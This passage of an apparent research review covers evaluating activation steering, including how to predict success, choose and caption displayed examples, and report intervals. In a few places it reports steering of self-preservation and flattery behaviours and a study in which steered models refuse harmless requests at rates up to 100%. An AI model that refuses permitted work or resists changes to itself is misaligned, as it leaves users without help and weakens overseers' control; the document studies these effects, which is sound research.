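Before steering anything, researchers can predict fairly well which behaviours and layers will be hard to steer. Hundia and colleagues calculated d′ at 22 layers from the training examples alone. They steered only at the three layers with the highest values and kept the best one. In multiple-choice tests, this gave a median of 97% of the improvement available from searching every layer. In free text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on how they built the vectors.

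*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different measure, based on the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. A concept's score was how often this gave the right word at the layer where it did so most often. Across up to 24 simple concepts, such as Europe versus Asia, the score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on each of five models.

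Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and hardly steered the model. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 on the larger ones. The measure is therefore good at ruling out concepts that will hardly steer, but less good at ranking the rest on small models. It also works only for behaviours that one word can express, which excludes traits such as flattery.

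Predicting failures on individual prompts is harder. Billa grouped failed prompts automatically by properties of their activations and found four types.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They point away from the target concept |
| Looks like a success | 10–35% | They resemble those of successful prompts |
| Unstable | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects on the output |
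| Low engagement | About 10% | They respond little to changes and contain little of the concept |

The ranges are wide because they come from only three task families, and the groups overlapped somewhat. Billa interprets the "wrong direction" failures as gaps in the model's knowledge, but this is uncertain, since a prompt with a different correct answer might point away from the target even if the model knows the subject well. In the "looks like a success" group, the right word usually ranked second to fifth. None of the measured properties distinguished these prompts from successful ones, so a researcher could not have used them to identify these failures in advance.

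Side effects may be partly predictable too. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses measurements taken before steering to predict how stable a feature's effect will be and how much else will change. On Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions were much better than ones based only on how often or how strongly the feature was active. The evidence supports screening features this way, but it doesn't establish that the side effects have the same cause in every model.

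The steered model's first few tokens provide more information for predicting whether steering will work. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations at up to the first six tokens, with and without steering. For mean-difference vectors, it scored about 0.8 out of 1 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. It caught 87% to 93% of over-steered answers, probably because excessive steering distorts the activations in a recognisable way. It was less reliable at telling too little steering from just enough, and mistook 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering.

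After the model has answered, researchers can try to check whether steering worked without using a human or a judging model. Hundia and colleagues passed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and noted which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. In multiple-choice tests, this check almost perfectly identified the successfully steered answers for three of the five behaviours, all of which had a high d′. For flattery and self-preservation, it was little better than chance. In free text, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, so the check can't yet replace reading the answers.

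## Proposals for choosing, labelling and measuring the examples shown

An author may test a direction on hundreds of anchors but can print only a few. There are several rules for choosing them, and readers miss something different with each one.

To compare the rules, suppose a direction steers a language model towards formal writing. The prompts come from a public collection of writing requests, 5% of which ask for legal text. The effect is clean on 80% of the ordinary prompts but on only 10% of the legal ones, where the model often replaces precise legal terms with pompous phrases. The overall clean rate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 76.5%.

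### What readers learn from each rule

| Rule for choosing rows | What readers learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random anchors, with published seeds | Roughly how often the effect is clean | Rare kinds of failure |
| The same anchors for every method | Which method does better from the same start | Failures outside the shared set |
| Some anchors from each group | How the effect works on rare kinds of anchor | How common each kind is |
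| Fixed percentiles of a score | The range of ordinary results | The tails, and anything the score doesn't measure |
| Best, median and worst | The extremes | How often the extremes occur |
| Hand-picked, with the number tried | That a clean effect exists | What the other anchors looked like |

With six random prompts, about 80% of figures would contain at least one bad row, which is a fair warning that the direction sometimes fails. But about 74% would contain no legal prompt, so most readers would not learn that the direction works worst on legal prompts.

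Sampling within groups fixes this. A figure with three ordinary prompts and three legal ones would almost certainly include a legal failure. On average, though, only 45% of its rows would be clean, so the author has to state how common each group is. The author also needs to know which groups matter. The GANSpace wrinkle edit, for example, has no significant effect on children, and sampling faces by hair colour would probably not have shown that.

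To use percentiles, the author scores every tested anchor, sorts them, and prints, for example, the ones at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Once the anchors are scored, the author has no choice over which ones to show. But a failure that affects fewer than 10% of anchors may never appear. If the score measures only formality, the row at the 90th percentile could be very formal but factually wrong.

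Printing the best, median and worst rows shows the tails, but the worst row depends on how many anchors the author tested. If 1% of anchors fail badly, an author who tests 20 has an 18% chance of finding a bad failure, and one who tests 300 has a 95% chance. More thorough testing therefore tends to produce a worse-looking figure, so this rule is fair only if the caption gives the number tested.

Using the same anchors for every method makes a comparison more informative. Suppose method A is clean on 80 of 100 anchors and method B on 70 of the same 100. If B never succeeds where A fails, A alone succeeds on ten anchors and B alone on none, which would happen by luck about once in 500 tries. If A alone succeeds on 25 and B alone on 15, the totals are still 80 and 70, but a gap that large would arise by luck about 15% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if each method has its own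 anchors. Sharing seeds only works when the methods steer the same model, because the same seed gives unrelated pictures in two different generators. To compare generators, authors can start from the same photographs.

Hand-picked rows are still useful for showing what a direction can do, if the author says how many candidates there were. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy passages, reports testing 224 combinations of settings and keeping eight. It also reports that steering from calm to storm was easy and steering from storm to calm was harder. Readers would miss this difference if the table showed only calm-to-storm examples. For a figure, the author should also count the successes among the rejected candidates.

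### How authors can still improve a random figure

Publishing the seeds lets other people reproduce the rows, but it doesn't prove that the author drew only once. With the formality direction, each draw of six prompts has a 20% chance of giving six clean rows. An author who tried ten seeds would have an 89% chance of getting six clean rows at least once.

Some image-generator seeds also give better results than others across many prompts. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) identified 65 "golden" seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 67 for SDXL Turbo, then tested them on 10,000 new prompts. Images from these seeds scored significantly better for quality and human preference than images from random seeds. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some seeds produce much more accurate numbers and positions of objects. Neither result is about directions, but better starting pictures may well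 give better-looking rows. An author who reuses a favourite list of seeds could therefore gain an advantage without comparing edits.

Authors can also narrow the population before drawing examples from it. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) label a page of generated faces "uncurated" in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN. The caption discloses that they drew the faces with truncation at 0.7 in the layers that control coarse features. But they calculated their Fréchet Inception Distances without truncation, so the pictures and the scores describe different populations. They also selected which scores to report, giving the lowest distance reached at any point in training. "Uncurated" fairly describes how they chose the pictures, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the faces were typical of the model's full range.

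Fixing the selection rule beforehand prevents most cherry-picking. Before looking at any test outputs, the author posts a dated plan that names the model, direction, strength, population, number of rows and test for a clean effect. An author could still try many random seeds in private and register the best one. One solution is to take the seed from a public lottery draw held after the plan is posted. An author could also post several plans and publish only one result, so the plans have to be easy for others to find.

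Even careful researchers can reuse the examples that guided a choice in their main results. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered stories towards or away from events that change the relationships between characters. In a pilot with 30 stories per setting, steering worked in both directions on the model OLMo but not on Gemma, so they used OLMo for the main experiment. That experiment had 100 stories per setting, including all 30 pilot seeds. Any luck on the pilot seeds could have both favoured the choice of OLMo and improved its main result. Jung and colleagues disclose the overlap and the failure on Gemma. Reporting separate results for the 70 new seeds would have solved the problem.

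### Letting readers look through everything

Authors can also publish all their outputs online. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help much if nobody can look through them. Karras and colleagues released 100,000 generated images in 1,000 folders, which readers had to open one by one. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (Assogba, Pearce and Elliott, 2023) introduces Ravel, a browser built to make such collections usable.

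They first interviewed four research scientists and engineers who train and evaluate image generators at one large technology company. All four combined numerical scores with looking at pictures and were dissatisfied with the Fréchet Inception Distance as the main score. The interviewees didn't look at many pictures. One looked at about 64 per evaluation step and never more than 100. Another looked at 200 or more when working alone but about 50 with a team, because a group found it hard to agree on more than that.

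Assogba and colleagues also report an assumption that authors pick the best images for their papers, but they don't say how many of the four people shared it. This is evidence that practitioners distrust published examples, but it can't show how often authors cherry-pick.

Ravel uses an image-recognition network to group similar pictures into a few hundred clusters, with real and generated pictures side by side. It then scores each cluster on precision, which is low where the generated pictures don't resemble real ones, and recall, which is low where the model fails to cover the variety of the real ones. Users can go straight to the clusters with the worst scores.

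Assogba and colleagues tried this on 60,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 model and 67,542 photographs from its training data. The ten clusters with the lowest precision all contained generated faces with obvious defects, often where the real photographs showed face paint, hands or microphones. A user could quickly scan the roughly 4,200 generated faces in these ten clusters.

They also tested PULSE, a program that turns a tiny, blurred portrait into a sharp one. It produced no output for 7,908 of 30,000 portraits, and common failures included people in hats or sunglasses. A random sample of outputs would leave these cases out. The same can happen with traversals if an author samples only from the anchors that a program processed successfully. The author should sample from the inputs instead and count each missing output as a failure.

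Five people, three of whom had taken part in the interviews, then used Ravel in one-hour sessions. When they explored the face model, four of the five were surprised to find that it couldn't draw face paint. One of the five, a member of the team that had trained the model, discovered that it couldn't generate a style of fuzzy winter hat that was fairly common in the training photographs.

The study involved only six people, whom Assogba and colleagues recruited for convenience from a single company. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people find more failures with Ravel than they would by scrolling through examples for an hour. Ravel works well for finding failures, but users tend to start with the worst clusters, so authors still need a random sample to estimate how common the failures are.

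Ravel shows single pictures, but judging a direction requires whole rows. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) presents a tool that moves many codes along the same direction and uses image classifiers to score attributes such as smiling and age at each step. For every row and attribute, the tool fits a straight line to the scores and plots the line's slope against how well it fits. A good smile direction gives a cluster of steep, well-fitting lines for smiling and flat lines for unrelated attributes.

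The tool first removes each code's own component along the direction, so every row covers the same range. Otherwise, a face already smiling would have less room to change.

With one smile direction, Jeong and colleagues noticed a few rows in which the score for bags under the eyes fell instead of rising as usual. In the pictures, these faces gained glasses as they smiled. Another smile direction worked best on a group of codes that produced images of children. A figure with six rows could easily leave out both patterns. The plots' main weakness is that they cover only the attributes that the classifiers measure.

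### Showing where steering fails

Steering researchers have made similar proposals for language models. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that evaluations have relied too much on subjective demonstrations. They propose four criteria for a good test:

1. It uses open-ended text, because that is how people use the model.
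2. It takes account of how confident the model is in the words it produces.
3. It allows fair comparisons between different behaviours.
4. It compares the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

They illustrate the first criterion with a vector meant to make a model accept changes to itself. They asked the steered model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when the question listed two answers to choose from, but without the list it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. Although this is only one prompt, it shows that success on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee success in ordinary text.

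The second criterion addresses a weakness of any table of printed answers, which is that an answer can depend on the random seed. A vector meant to make the model short-sighted seemed to fail, because the steered model still chose to wait a year for a better car. But its next word was equally likely to be "latter", which led to waiting, or "immediate" (39% each), so another seed could have made the same vector look successful.

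Pres and colleagues then tested two steering methods on Llama 2 7B, using 50 open-ended prompts for each dataset. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured separately how steering changed the likelihood of each kind of continuation, and reported the results for the 25%, 50% and 75% of continuations on which the unsteered model had the most room to improve.

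In the hardest quarter, one method made truthful continuations more likely by 0.08 on the paper's scale and untruthful ones less likely by the same amount. The short-sightedness vector made far-sighted continuations less likely by 0.05 and short-sighted ones less likely by 0.02. A score based only on the difference between the two would have counted this as an improvement of 0.03, even though the vector was meant to make short-sighted continuations more likely.

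They conclude that some methods work less well than earlier papers had reported. But their test only partly meets their own first criterion, because the model rates text written by GPT-4 instead of writing its own. They also report no intervals, and many of the effects are only 0.01 or 0.02, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

Researchers from the groups behind this work and the study by Tan and colleagues have also called on the field to look for and show examples where steering fails. They want more realistic tests, such as long conversations, and common benchmarks, because most methods have been tested mainly on datasets made for them. They also recommend checking whether steering damages the model's other abilities, for instance with small versions of standard benchmarks.

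This is good advice, but it doesn't specify how authors should choose the failures. A spectacular failure can be as unrepresentative as a perfect success, and an author could pick a mild one to look candid. Printing the first failure in the order of the random draw would avoid both problems, as long as authors also report the number of failures in the caption.

### Which numbers belong beside the figure

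*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to reporting everything a reader would need. It tests vectors that make two models refuse more or fewer requests, using 100 prompts from each of five benchmarks. The appendix gives the success rate and its standard error at many steering strengths, beside the shares of degenerate and off-topic answers. It also includes a random direction. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, when the goal was to make it refuse more.

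| Strength | Steering vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% ± 4.7 | 32% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 75% ± 4.3 | 28% ± 4.5 |
| 4 | 93% ± 2.6 | 19% ± 3.9 |
| 6 | 99% ± 1.0 | 11% ± 3.1 |
| 8 | 100% ± 0.0 | 10% ± 3.0 |

**A clean rate with an interval.** The entry "100% ± 0.0" is a known problem with standard errors for small samples. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever every prompt succeeds or every prompt fails, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results, where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

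[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of anchors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 100 successes out of 100, it runs from 96% to 100%.

Both intervals assume that the anchors are independent. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) allowed for related results by resampling them in whole groups, which made its intervals 9% to 30% wider. The wider intervals did not change any of its 63 conclusions about whether an interval excluded zero, but they might have if an interval had ended closer to zero.

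**One strength for all prompts.** Bodin and colleagues' headline score counts a prompt as a success if steering works at any of the strengths they tried. On ordinary instructions, the vector in the table scored 94%. It made the model refuse 15% of these instructions at strength 4, 79% at 6 and 92% at 8. A user who must pick one strength needs these separate rates, which are in the detailed tables.

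**The spread and the share of reversed effects.** A caption should also give the range that covers, say, the middle 80% of anchors, and the share with reversed effects. In free text, chance differences between completions inflate both numbers. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5. About 2% of prompts would truly have reversed effects. If repeated measurements on the same prompt also varied with a standard deviation of 10, about 19% of prompts would look reversed with one measurement each, and about 5% with the average of ten.

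**Side effects at matched strength.** A method can seem to have fewer side effects only because it steers more weakly. Bodin and colleagues scaled all their vectors to the same length, since longer vectors would otherwise have looked more efficient. But vectors of equal length can still differ greatly in effect. *Steer Like the LLM* instead searches for the strength at which each method's answers reach the same average coherence, then compares how strongly the answers show the intended trait. Authors can also match the intended effect and compare the side effects, which comes closer to measuring how clean an effect is.

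**Several random directions.** Comparisons with several random directions can reveal general disturbance from steering that a comparison with the unsteered model alone would miss. In the table above, the random direction cut refusals from 32% to 10%. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, the random direction also made events about relationships less common at the two highest strengths.

One random direction may be unusual, so it is better to use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* drew five random directions, each as long as the steering vector. With the original answer format, the standardised effect was between 4.84 and 5.06 for all five, so the choice of direction hardly mattered there. The effect was close to zero for all five with a reversed format.

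Jung and colleagues also kept failed outputs in their analysis, counting each story without events as zero. At the highest strength, steering raised the share of relationship events by 26 percentage points, but seven of the 100 stories contained no events and eight had disruptive repetition. Dropping the stories without events would probably have made the effect look larger, because the zeros lower the average.

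### What these proposals cost, and how far to trust automatic judges

Space is the smallest obstacle to showing more examples, because an author can put six rows in the paper and the rest online. Rating the outputs takes much longer than posting them, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. This works better if the instructions don't reveal which answer the judge should prefer. The judge's instructions in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) name the intended direction, label one response as steered, and call for a rating of how well that response matches the direction. This information might bias the judge toward finding the effect. Jung and colleagues avoided this by hiding which stories they had steered.

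A judge can also be wrong without being biased towards steering. Bodin and colleagues' judge marked 46.3% of the responses to harmless requests as refusals, while a search for explicit refusal phrases found them in 34.4%. The judge may be right about most of the difference, since a model can refuse politely without using a standard phrase. But the gap of about 12 percentage points is larger than most of the standard errors in the paper's tables, which Bodin and colleagues acknowledge don't include judging errors.

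An author can correct for the judge's errors if people check some of the answers. Suppose these checks show that the judge accepts a share s of the truly clean rows and a share f of the rest. The true clean rate is then (observed rate − f)/(s − f). With s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, a direction with a true rate of 76.5% would have an observed rate of 77%, but one with a true rate of 30% would have an observed rate of 42.5%, which is a much larger error. People need to check steered answers in particular, because steering can produce odd text on which the judge makes different mistakes. In Jung and colleagues' study, people checked the labels only on unsteered stories.

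Of these proposals, the advice on intervals has the best support, because Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with known answers. A small user study supports Ravel, and Jeong and colleagues demonstrate their tool on their own examples. Pres and colleagues applied their criteria and reached different conclusions from earlier work, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the new conclusions right.

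None of these studies tested whether readers judge a direction more accurately when they see random rows, percentiles or a better caption. Researchers could easily test this by taking directions with known clean rates, showing each reader one kind of figure, and asking for an estimate of the rate. Until someone does, the case for the display rules rests mostly on probability, which is a strong argument for random sampling but doesn't establish whether readers notice a line in a caption.

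### A protocol and caption for the formality direction

An author could test the invented formality direction as follows:

1. Draw 60 prompts from the public collection and use them to choose the layer and strength. Remove them from the collection afterwards.
2. Use the same 60 prompts to write an instruction, such as "write formally", that raises formality by about as much as the steering does.
3. Post a dated plan with every setting, the definition of a clean effect and the rule for choosing rows. Name a future lottery draw that will supply the seed.
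4. After the lottery draw, select 200 prompts at random. Then select another 40 from the remaining legal prompts, because the first sample will contain only about ten.
5. Generate ten completions per prompt with steering, ten without, ten with the instruction, and ten with each of five random directions of the same length. Keep every output, including broken ones.
6. Ask two people to compare the first steered and unsteered completions for each prompt, in random order and without labels. They say which text is more formal and whether anything else differs. A third person settles disagreements. They repeat this for the instruction on the 200 main prompts.
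7. Use an automatic judge, also without labels, to score the formality of all the completions from 0 to 100.
8. Print the first six prompts from the main sample and the first two from the legal sample. Put everything else online.

The two raters would compare 440 pairs each. At a minute per pair, this takes about 15 hours in total, plus the time to settle disagreements. That is a lot for one figure, but not for a paper whose main claim is that the direction works. The caption might read:

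> This figure shows steering towards formal writing at layer 14 with strength 6. Rows 1–6 are the first six of 200 random writing requests, and rows 7–8 are the first two of 40 random legal requests. The plan went online on 1 March, and the random seed is the lottery result of 3 March. Steering changes a delivery date in row 4 and removes necessary legal terms in rows 7 and 8. The effect was clean on 153 of the 200 writing requests (77%, 95% interval 70–82%) and on 5 of the 40 legal requests (13%, interval 5–26%). Formality rose by a median of 18 points, with the middle 80% of requests ranging from 3 to 31. The effect was reversed on 12 of 200 requests (6%, interval 3–10%). Steering changed something other than formality on 28 of 200 requests, compared with 15 for a written instruction that raised formality equally. Five random directions gave median changes of −2 to 3 points. All outputs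 are online.

In this invented case, readers would learn from the caption that the direction usually works, that they shouldn't use it for legal text, and that asking the model to write formally has fewer side effects, none of which they could learn from four clean rows picked by hand.

An author with less time could have the raters compare only the 200 main pairs, skipping the legal sample, the written instruction and the random directions. This would take under seven hours. The caption could then be shorter: "First six of 200 random requests; effect clean on 153 (95% interval 70–82%); all outputs online."
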